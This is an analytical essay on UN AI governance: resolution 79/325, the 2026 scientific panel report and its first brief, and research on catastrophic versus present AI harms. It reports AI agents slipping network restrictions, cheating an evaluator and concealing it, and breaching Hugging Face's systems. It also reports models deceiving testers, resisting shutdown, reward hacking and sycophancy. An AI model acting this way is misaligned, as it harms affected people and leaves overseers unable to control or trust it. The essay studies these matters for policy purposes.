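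The choice of initiatives makes the figure more dramatic. One was a ministerial statement by the G7, the same seven countries that had joined every initiative, and another came from the G20. The advisory body also left out UN documents on AI, in which far more countries took part. Still, the hosts at Bletchley and in Seoul could have invited more governments, and who is absent affects what a meeting discusses. The advisory body argued that priorities of the missing regions, such as computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and AI in armed conflict, received relatively little attention in the main initiatives.

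Lack of access to data and expertise contributes to both present and catastrophic risks. Developers have little data in many languages, so their systems are less useful to speakers of those languages and can be biased. A government without its own experts will struggle to check either a welfare algorithm or a model that might help make weapons. Access can also conflict with safety, because sharing a model's weights lets a small company in Nairobi adapt it cheaply but makes a dangerous model impossible to recall. The members wanted the resources that countries share to include open models, and the accompanying training and tools to include safety testing.

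### What happened to the seven recommendations

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital technology, on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out. They had been negotiating it for months, so the final report can't have had much effect on its wording. The interim report, which had already proposed a scientific body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, had more time to influence it. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* contains the wording on the panel and the dialogue.

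Almost a year later, the General Assembly set the rules for both in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The table labels each recommendation by the agenda it mainly serves.

| Recommendation | Agenda | In the Compact | In resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Shared | Adopted | Created, with fewer required reports |
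| Policy dialogue | Shared | Adopted | Created, with one meeting a year instead of two |
| Exchange on technical standards | Shared | Replaced by a call for standards bodies to cooperate | Left out |
| Network to build skills and share computing power | Access | Replaced by general support for such work | A topic for the dialogue |
| Global fund for AI | Access | Replaced by a request for voluntary financing options | Left out |
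| Framework for AI training data | Mostly access | Replaced by wider talks on governing data | Left out, though open data is a topic for the dialogue |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Other | Replaced by plans for a broader digital office | Existing staff support the panel and dialogue |

None of the seven proposals addresses only present harms or only catastrophic risks. Three address both, three are mainly about access, and the seventh, an office, was to support the other six. The resolution created institutions for two of the three that address both, but for none of the access proposals.

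The fund shows how far the result fell short of the proposal. The members estimated that it would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services. Even the lower figure is about six times what donors gave in 2023 to the Joint SDG Fund, an existing UN fund for development. Private donors had given that fund only $83,155 since 2017. The members included these numbers in their report, so they probably didn't expect the money to be easy to raise.

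Yet the resolution states that the dialogue's purpose is access. Governments and others are to discuss AI "with a view to" helping it contribute to the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. The resolution does not name discrimination, fraud, biological weapons or loss of control, although its topics for discussion include human rights, human oversight and "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. Its text gives more weight to access than its mandates do, as the text of Order 14110 did with present harms.

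### The design of the panel and the dialogue

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country or employer. The members must therefore come from at least 20 countries, and the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can have only two each. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

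Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not bar people who work for AI companies. It does bar UN employees.

The panel's main task is to publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Like Bengio's International AI Safety Report, it cannot prescribe policy. The advisory body had also wanted quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports whenever new risks emerged. The resolution lets the panel add thematic briefs if it thinks they are necessary, so its members can respond to a sudden danger but don't have to. They published a preliminary report in July 2026, which the United Nations called the panel's first output.

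The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, first in Geneva in 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The advisory body had proposed two meetings a year, one mainly on opportunities and one mainly on risks. The annual meeting instead covers both, along with a session for ministers and a presentation of the panel's report.

The resolution also omits two of the advisory body's proposals that mattered for severe risks. The advisory body wanted countries to use the dialogue to voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. It also suggested that an early priority for discussion be thresholds for dangerous AI, which ministers in Seoul had promised to work on. The co-chairs of each dialogue choose its main topics, so they could still bring both proposals back.

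The dialogue can produce a summary by its co-chairs and, after the second meeting, some "common understandings" between governments, but it cannot adopt binding rules. Funding is also limited because the Secretary-General has to support both bodies "within existing resources", which means taking staff time from other work. Governments, foundations and companies may contribute if they do so publicly. An AI company could therefore help pay for a panel that assesses its products, and the resolution does not cap its contribution. Success will depend on independence, resources and broad participation, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*.

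Support from the United States did not last. When the Assembly appointed the panel, an American representative said the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The Inquirer also reports a complaint that the selection was not transparent. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The fear of ceding authority is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which gives the panel none. But without American support, the panel may find it harder to get information from American companies.

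The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Compact, in the session that begins in September 2027.

### The exclusion of military AI

The resolution limits the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI, a limit that grew stricter during negotiations. In a June 2025 UN General Assembly draft, "non-military" described only the scope of the Compact. The next draft stated that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI. By 17 July, the text had extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, and the final version kept it.

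The panel therefore cannot assess the use of AI by armies, which ranked second among the experts' worries in the advisory body's survey. This excludes both a present harm, since armies already use AI in war, and a possible catastrophe caused by automated escalation. The panel can probably still study whether a chatbot could help terrorists make a pathogen, because terrorists are not a military, though a state's use of the same chatbot in a weapons programme would fall outside its scope.

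There are reasons to keep military and civilian AI apart. Governments share little about their weapons, and several might have blocked a panel that asked about them. Diplomats can also discuss military AI elsewhere, including under a separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which excludes civilian AI. But the technology is harder to divide, because an army can adapt a commercial model to choose targets. The panel could then examine the model as its developer sold it, but not what the army did with it.

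## The UN Scientific Panel's first findings and the Geneva dialogue

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. They wrote their first report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript of remarks at the launch by Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio. The *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its figures run only to May.

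The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to agree with every point. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because people from 37 countries had to accept it and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Experts disagree sharply about loss of control, so the report probably describes that risk more mildly than Bengio would have alone, and perhaps more strongly than some other members would have liked.

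### How much space each agenda gets

The panel sorted its findings into seven domains, each with a list of key points. The table below codes those points the same way as the provisions of Order 14110. Jobs, the benefits of AI and unequal access to it count as "other". The page counts follow the same method as those for the International AI Safety Report.

| Domain | Pages | Key points | Present | Catastrophic | Shared | Other |
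|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI science | 4 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Economy | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Security, systems and environment | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Management and governance | 3 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
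| Total | 18 | 71 | 18 | 2 | 7 | 44 |

Of the 71 points, 18 concern present harms, 2 concern catastrophic risks, and 44 (62%) concern neither. The other 7 concern both, and counting them all as catastrophic would still leave present harms ahead, 18 to 9. Another coder would classify a few points differently, but probably not enough to reverse the order. Many of the 44 are about which countries can use AI and which can build it, a subject that also filled much of the advisory body's 2024 report.

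These counts understate the attention to loss of control, because an earlier chapter covers it more fully. That chapter has about a page on AI agents, which begins with loss of control, and a passage on models that deceive their testers. But it also has about two pages on disinformation and persuasion and another two on human rights, so present harms get more space there too.

The report also has ten boxes on particular topics, none of them mainly about loss of control. Three are about present harms: deaths linked to chatbots, deepfakes in elections, and mistranslations that could kill a patient. In one example, a system translating into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The longest box is about AI models that find flaws in software, which can help both attackers and defenders. Another weighs the benefits of open models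 against their misuse. The remaining five explain how AI works and spreads, or describe uses such as tutoring and forecasting food shortages.

Biological weapons get even less space. February's International AI Safety Report covered them and chemical weapons together in seven pages, but the panel's report gives them little more than a clause in the box on hacking and an entry in a list of evidence gaps. The panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. It considered misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups part of its remit but excluded military uses, as resolution 79/325 requires.

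### Bias and loss of control in one sentence

The panel sometimes covers present and catastrophic risks in the same sentence. For example, it lists bias, deception by AI systems, sycophancy and loss of control as prominent "alignment" risks, which arise when a system's behaviour diverges from human goals and values. This puts a hiring tool that rejects women in the same category as a system that nobody can switch off.

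Sycophancy is the best argument for this grouping. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a chatbot trained to produce answers people like may learn to flatter. Its developers wanted it to be helpful, but the training rewarded something slightly different. A much more capable system might exploit a similar gap in a more dangerous way, for example by hiding its mistakes from the people who evaluate it.

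Bias fits less well. The hospital algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for need did diverge from what its designers wanted. But the phrase "human goals" does not specify whose goals count, and an employer might be content with software that rejects older applicants. That software would match its owner's goals, so better alignment research would not help the applicants, who need an enforced law against age discrimination.

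Another sentence in the executive summary mixes the two agendas more confusingly. It warns of "catastrophic outcomes", for example from novices who use AI maliciously in areas such as fraud, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. An engineered pathogen could cause a catastrophe, but it is hard to see how fraud, which ruins individual victims every day, would kill very many people or permanently disempower humanity. A minister who read the summary could not tell which of these misuses the panel considered catastrophic.

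### The evidence for each kind of harm

The table compares the evidence for three documented harms with the evidence for loss of control.

| Harm | Main evidence in the report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made images of child abuse | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. A British watchdog assessed more than 8,000 AI-made images and videos in 2025 | Figures for a single year cannot show how fast the problem is growing |
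| Deaths linked to chatbots | Lawsuits, and a mother's testimony to the US Congress | The lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed, which is hard to prove |
| Deepfakes in elections | Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries within a year | Experts dispute how far AI interfered in particular elections |
| Loss of control | In laboratory tests, AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down | The tests do not show how likely this is outside a laboratory |

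The evidence on child abuse images is the strongest of the four, because the images exist and producing them is itself harmful. Even here, the panel's figures do not support its description of the material as "increasing exponentially".

The executive summary also refers to "documented deaths" linked to sycophantic chatbots. The deaths are real, but the panel is more careful about their cause in later chapters, where it mostly reports what families have alleged in court. In the case the panel describes at length, a 14-year-old boy told a chatbot about severe distress. The chatbot did not suggest professional help or alert an adult, and encouraged his fantasy of joining it. The panel cites studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions with chatbots used for mental health. At least 24% of American adults have used chatbots for therapy or companionship, so even a much lower rate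 could affect many people.

The panel covers discrimination in less depth than either of these subjects. It states that biased AI can lead to discrimination, often against women, children and racial minorities. But it gives no figure for how often automated systems wrongly deny someone a job, a loan or a benefit, and no case comparable to the Dutch benefits scandal. Its focus on general-purpose AI is probably part of the reason, as with the International AI Safety Report.

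For loss of control, the panel relies on laboratory findings that AI models can deceive people, recognise when they are being tested and resist being shut down. It adds that AI companies reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which might speed up progress and make later systems harder to control. These findings make the danger plausible but do not show how likely it is. In its paragraph on loss of control, the panel says the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, but cites no study for this.

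The panel also argues that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. The lack of a guarantee matters for a system with access to a power grid, where a single failure could be disastrous, but it is not evidence that such a failure will happen. The panel's list of gaps in the evidence includes jobs, biological weapons and the environment but omits loss of control, about which researchers arguably know least. The panel calls the list a set of examples, so the omission may mean little.

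Overall, the panel did not hold catastrophic risks to a looser standard than present harms. Its summary statements on both are sometimes stronger than the supporting details justify. Better records could settle most of the questions about present harms, but they cannot show what a more capable system would do.

### What the co-chairs and the press emphasised

The publicity gave a different impression from the report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its press release that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause "catastrophic harm", either by itself or through malicious users. Ressa called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, spoke about workers losing their jobs and communities depending on systems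 built without them in mind.

The press release does not mention discrimination, deepfakes or the deaths linked to chatbots, and child safety appears only in the name of a domain. The report has nine times as many key points on present harms as on catastrophic risks, but the press release barely mentions present harms. One reason may be that a press release needs a single message, and the speed of AI progress sounds newer than bias. Bengio's views probably mattered too, since the release quotes the co-chairs rather than the other 38 members.

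The co-chairs discussed more topics when they spoke to reporters. Ressa's three headlines were that progress is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed. She then spoke at greater length about disinformation, which she had experienced as a journalist in the Philippines. She thought the report's strongest directional claim was that governments should regulate the systems that spread persuasive content instead of policing individual posts. Bengio mentioned human rights and the environment as well as catastrophe. He also described a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, but said he was agnostic about whether and when it would happen.

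Ten reporters asked questions, five of them about the concentration of power or the gap between rich and poor countries. None asked about child abuse images or discrimination. Only one raised the end of humanity, in a comparison with climate change.

News stories from Xinhua, China's state news agency, and the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin were both accurate, but Xinhua's readers would have come away less alarmed. Xinhua used a neutral headline about the release of a report on AI governance. It also shortened Ressa's quotation, keeping the statement that the risks were too high but omitting that they extended to "our species". Le Poidevin's wire story covered self-improving AI and the growing abilities of agents, and gave loss of control as its first example of the panel's safety concerns.

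### The dialogue in Geneva

Governments met on 6 and 7 July to discuss AI policy, with the panel's report as a common starting point. The meeting could not adopt binding rules, so the points participants emphasised are the best evidence of their priorities.

The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, emphasised access to AI in its statement and did not mention human rights. This suggests that access was easier to agree on. It does not show that members reject human rights, since a large and varied group can put only what everyone accepts into a joint text. Bengio had noticed the same concern when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, where member states asked many questions about the gap between countries, concentrated power and their own sovereignty.

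The report's figures help explain these questions. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries have 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. A debate about how to test such models can seem remote to a government that has none of its own.

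Speakers also discussed present harms. Sima Bahous, head of UN Women, the UN's gender equality agency, presented a survey of women working as human rights defenders, activists and journalists (UN News, 2026). One in four had experienced online violence involving AI, and 6% had been victims of deepfakes or other manipulated images. These women are more exposed to abuse than most people, so the figures do not apply to women in general. But Bahous pointed out that much of the abuse goes unreported. Another United Nations transcript records that a speaker at the June meeting had raised reports of chatbots encouraging teenagers towards suicide.

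Bengio used the occasion to criticise concentrated power, not only to warn about rogue systems. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), quotes him as saying that commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the speed and direction of AI.

Some civil-society critics wanted the panel to go much further. The Manushya Foundation called on it to make the ownership and business model of large technology companies its central finding, and complained that the UN had produced another report "indexing human suffering as footnotes". This complaint is more about what causes AI harms than about how to weigh present harms against future ones, since a company's business model could lead it both to release an addictive chatbot and to neglect the security of a dangerous model.

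An article in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine on technology and democracy, warned that the UN's plans to widen access to AI could make poorer countries more dependent on the firms that already dominate it, because the plans rely on private companies to invest in infrastructure and provide expertise. The panel had similarly warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over them. Cheap access to a foreign model would help a clinic, for example, but would not give the clinic's government any say in later changes to the model.

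### Whether the report hides human responsibility

On 16 July, Salvaggio traced the panel's definition of AI through earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. A 2023 revision dropped both "human-defined" and the reference to design. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design. The panel left out both, and described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from "experience".

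Salvaggio thinks this language makes AI sound like a creature acting on its own and draws attention away from the people who build it. Salvaggio also connects the language to Bengio's concern with existential risk, and makes the familiar argument that such warnings advertise AI companies' products.

The criticism is fair when applied to the definition and some other passages. The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", which leaves out the choices people made in training them. But many other passages hold people responsible. The panel describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable" and attributes it to choices about training, prompts and the algorithms that decide what users see. In the domain on democracy, it names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, which Salvaggio acknowledges and calls sensible. It also notes that private firms make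 many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that teaching the public about AI is no substitute for developer responsibility.

Bengio made the same point at the launch, saying that technology "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". So Salvaggio overstates the case against the report as a whole, although a reader who stopped at the definition would miss the contrary evidence.

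The criticism applies more to the passages on loss of control than to those on persuasion and on chatbots used by children, where companies and their choices are prominent. The passages on loss of control mostly describe what the AI systems do, such as scheming, deceiving and recognising tests. The section on agents mentions liability but ends with the hope that "we, as a society" will not build systems that could cause catastrophic harm, although the panel had explained a few pages earlier that only a handful of companies can build them.

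### A first brief on loss of control

In July the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as subjects for its thematic briefs, and said that briefs on sectors such as space and financial markets might follow. Ressa told reporters that the members had also discussed a brief on children. The list did not include loss of control, though the panel noted that other pressing issues might arise.

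One arose within weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

Two months later, on 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief describes how agents behaved between May and July, while OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. Nobody directed the individual steps. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent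 AI risks* (2026) puts the number of agents at 1,200 and reports that later generations operated undetected for weeks.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory.

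The panel draws two lessons from the breach. The immediate one is that the companies overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

The brief explains how training might do this. Developers reward a system for doing well on some test, and the system may find a way to score well without doing the intended task (reward hacking). It may also interfere with the process that assigns the reward (reward tampering). More capable systems are better at finding such loopholes and hiding their use. Safeguards that work today might therefore fail against later agents that understand and can plan around them.

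The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might happen, and it described the brief as an advance unedited version. It also declined to treat this uncertainty as reassuring, because stopping the agents in this incident does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

The evidence is also limited because the panel relied on what the two companies disclosed and on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had agreed to answer specific questions, not to search comprehensively for the root cause. The panel had warned in July that outsiders mostly see the safety data that developers choose to share, and its first brief was subject to the same constraint.

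The breach falls partly under both agendas. It has already affected a real company, so by timing it is a present harm. But 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has long ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem, acknowledges that such incidents have not caused significant damage. The breach mattered to the panel mainly as evidence about a possible catastrophe. It also provided evidence from a real incident, whereas the July report had relied on laboratory tests.

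At the end of September this was still the only brief on the panel's website, and none on children or the environment appears to have followed. That does not prove that the panel gave loss of control priority over those subjects, since a serious incident had just occurred and the General Assembly had allowed for briefs so that the panel could respond to events. But the panel had also described AI-made child abuse images as growing exponentially, which sounds urgent too. The incident will be a less convincing explanation if the panel has published nothing more on child safety by May 2027, when governments meet in New York for the second dialogue.

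### Misaligned agents or a careless company

The brief revived the dispute over responsibility. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it focused on the agents. In their view, the system did what its makers had built it to do. They argue that OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, blocked the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route.

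They also object to the brief's language. The panel included a disclaimer that words such as "cheat" and "try" do not imply a humanlike mind, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". This partly answers Salvaggio's complaint about the July report. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel then wrote of agents that "willingly" risked going unrewarded to benefit their group. They argue that an agent's written reasoning is only plausible text, and that nobody should infer motives from it.

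They are right that such text is poor evidence of an inner life. But for controlling an agent, whether it has motives matters less than whether its behaviour recurs and gets harder to detect. An agent that reliably conceals what it has done is dangerous even if it understands nothing. It can also be true both that OpenAI is at fault for weak containment and that its training methods produce agents that exploit it. The panel reported both, although its critics have a point that it spent far more of the brief on the agents.

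Tucker and colleagues would rely more on legal liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause and does not require anyone to settle the dispute about human extinction. The panel discussed liability but raised difficulties with proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. For a breach like the one at Hugging Face, the first two seem manageable, because investigators know whose agents were involved and courts already judge whether companies took reasonable care. The third is much harder to solve, because although a company can compensate another for a break-in, none could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court able to order compensation.

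## Whether treating both harms together takes attention or money from either

A close reading can show how a document's writers weighted present harms and catastrophic risks, but it can't show whether concern about one led people to do less about the other. Showing that requires evidence about the public, politicians, researchers and donors.

### Three claims and what each predicts

Some critics believe that catastrophic risk crowds out present harms once both are on the agenda. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* says that only a few years ago policymakers took AI risks to mean "actual, proven risks". It cites an American document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021, neither of which lists societal collapse. In September 2023, however, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen echoed the Center for AI Safety's extinction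 warning in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil recount in *AI going rogue?* (2026). If these critics are right, present harms should lose attention or money as catastrophic risk gains them.

The opposite worry is that catastrophic risk gets overlooked when it is one of many risks on a list. Price comes closest to this view, objecting to critics who want to push existential risk "aside, or into the distant future". A ministry could do the same less openly by mentioning loss of control far down a list and assigning nobody to work on it. If this worry is right, we would expect broad documents and committees to neglect catastrophic risk, and specialised bodies to give it more attention.

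Others think that the two agendas strengthen each other. The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* states this idea in its title. For example, a bill that covers both deepfakes and dangerous models might win votes from legislators who care about only one of them. If this view is right, attention to both harms should rise together, and joint measures should attract more support than separate ones.

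*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives a related reason to include present harms in AI safety. If people define AI safety as only the prevention of catastrophes, projects on present harms automatically lose priority, and politicians stop consulting experts on those harms. Present harms would then lose attention because they were excluded, not because they shared a document with catastrophic risks.

People often test these claims by comparing shares of funding, which can mislead. Suppose a foundation gives $9 million to work on present harms and $1 million to work on catastrophic risks, and a few years later gives $18 million and $12 million. The share for present harms has fallen from 90% to 60%, although the amount has doubled. This is crowding out only if the foundation would otherwise have given present harms more than $18 million, which we can't determine from its accounts.

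### What reading about catastrophe does to people's concern

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

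Participants read five short news items about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

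As expected, the catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
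| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so some results would probably have looked significant by chance, and they corrected for this. After the correction, only the first increase in capability remains clearly significant. The drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, the one result that supports the distraction argument, narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The drop did not recur in the larger third study. That study's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

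The results section reports no "consistent evidence" that existential narratives distract people from immediate harms. This is more accurate than the abstract, which says that such narratives do not diminish people's worries about those harms. The finding still seriously weakens the claim that warnings about extinction make the public stop caring about bias or job losses, since participants rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones whichever headlines they had read.

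The experiments have important limits. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, while the distraction argument is about years of coverage. They came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples only for gender and ideology. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, whereas a minister with a fixed budget has to divide the money between them.

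No other group seems to have repeated the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat chatbots as human, accepts that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals. It adds that they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that public concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. This fits the claim that the agendas help each other, because a campaign against catastrophe could gain supporters by talking about present harms, although a campaign that took this advice far enough would stop mentioning catastrophe.

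### What politicians and journalists discuss

Politicians do not always take up the public's concerns. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. When the public tweeted more about AI in general or its economic side, Congress tended to follow, but this did not happen with ethics. The data predate ChatGPT, and one group tweeting before another is weak evidence of influence. Still, a legislature could neglect both harms even if the public worried equally about them.

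Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*, studied speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT came out, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. If talk of catastrophe simply crowded out talk of ethics, talk of ethics should have fallen. But ChatGPT probably caused both to rise, so the fact that they rose together does not show that one helped the other.

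AI's harms may compete with economic growth for politicians' attention more than they compete with each other. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for passages on AI and work. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% about training, and 2.3% about compensating workers who lose out. Speeches on AI and work made up less than 1% of the total even in 2026. The study did not measure talk of catastrophe, but it does show that workers' worries about being replaced already compete with enthusiasm for the technology. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, similarly objects both to people who hail AI as a saviour and to those who fear it.

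Some evidence supports the claim that catastrophic risk is overlooked. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports by 18 US state committees on AI with 65 documents about AI risk, mostly academic. Unfair discrimination appears in 61% of the committees' reports and 63% of the other documents. AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes appears in 48% of the other documents and in none of the committees' reports. Only about three of the 18 committees mentioned the category that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

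Unlike the state committees, experts do raise catastrophic risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas, out of 24, in which they were most concerned that AI would cause harm by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of concentrated power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each area 12.5%, so the experts' concerns were widely spread. The state committees may have left out catastrophe because a state has more control over its schools and welfare offices than over frontier models. Catastrophe might never have appeared in their reports anyway, so it is hard to say that present harms pushed it out.

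*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response to the perceived crisis of 2023 and to talk of a threat to humanity. This is the best evidence that warnings of catastrophe can change a government's agenda, but it does not show that the government would otherwise have done more about discrimination.

News coverage of AI is mostly about harms other than catastrophic risks, which get far less attention there than the critics' essays suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news from 27 countries, found that societal risks, especially economic and political ones, got the most coverage, followed by risks to legal rights. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly found that journalists concentrate on tangible effects on society and rank misinformation higher than academic papers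 do.

### Where researchers and donors put their effort

Attention to catastrophic risk has grown most visibly in research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. "Safety" here means work on aligning, understanding or securing very capable systems, and "ethics" means work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

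| Papers accepted | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 |

Safety overtook ethics in 2025, and Silva and Oduro describe it as overshadowing ethics. But the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the conferences nearly tripled in size, so ethics grew faster than the field. At the seven mainstream conferences, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025. Safety's growth could have contributed to that fall, but the paper counts can't show what the same researchers or reviewers would have done without it.

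Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, and 8 mention race. But just 28 (1.3%) are mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by AI systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects closest to catastrophe. Most of the rest are about how models work inside, how to break their safeguards, or how to train them to behave. Some of these methods could help against both kinds of harm. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions count most research on bias in language models as ethics, which by itself makes safety research look less concerned with people.

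Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. This is evidence against the idea that the two agendas already strengthen each other, at least in research. However, the division is less strict than these figures suggest, since about half the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

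Donors are more unequal. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors to AI safety, where most of the money goes to work on catastrophic risks. Its estimates add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.9 billion in 2026, with some double counting. More than half the 2026 figure comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

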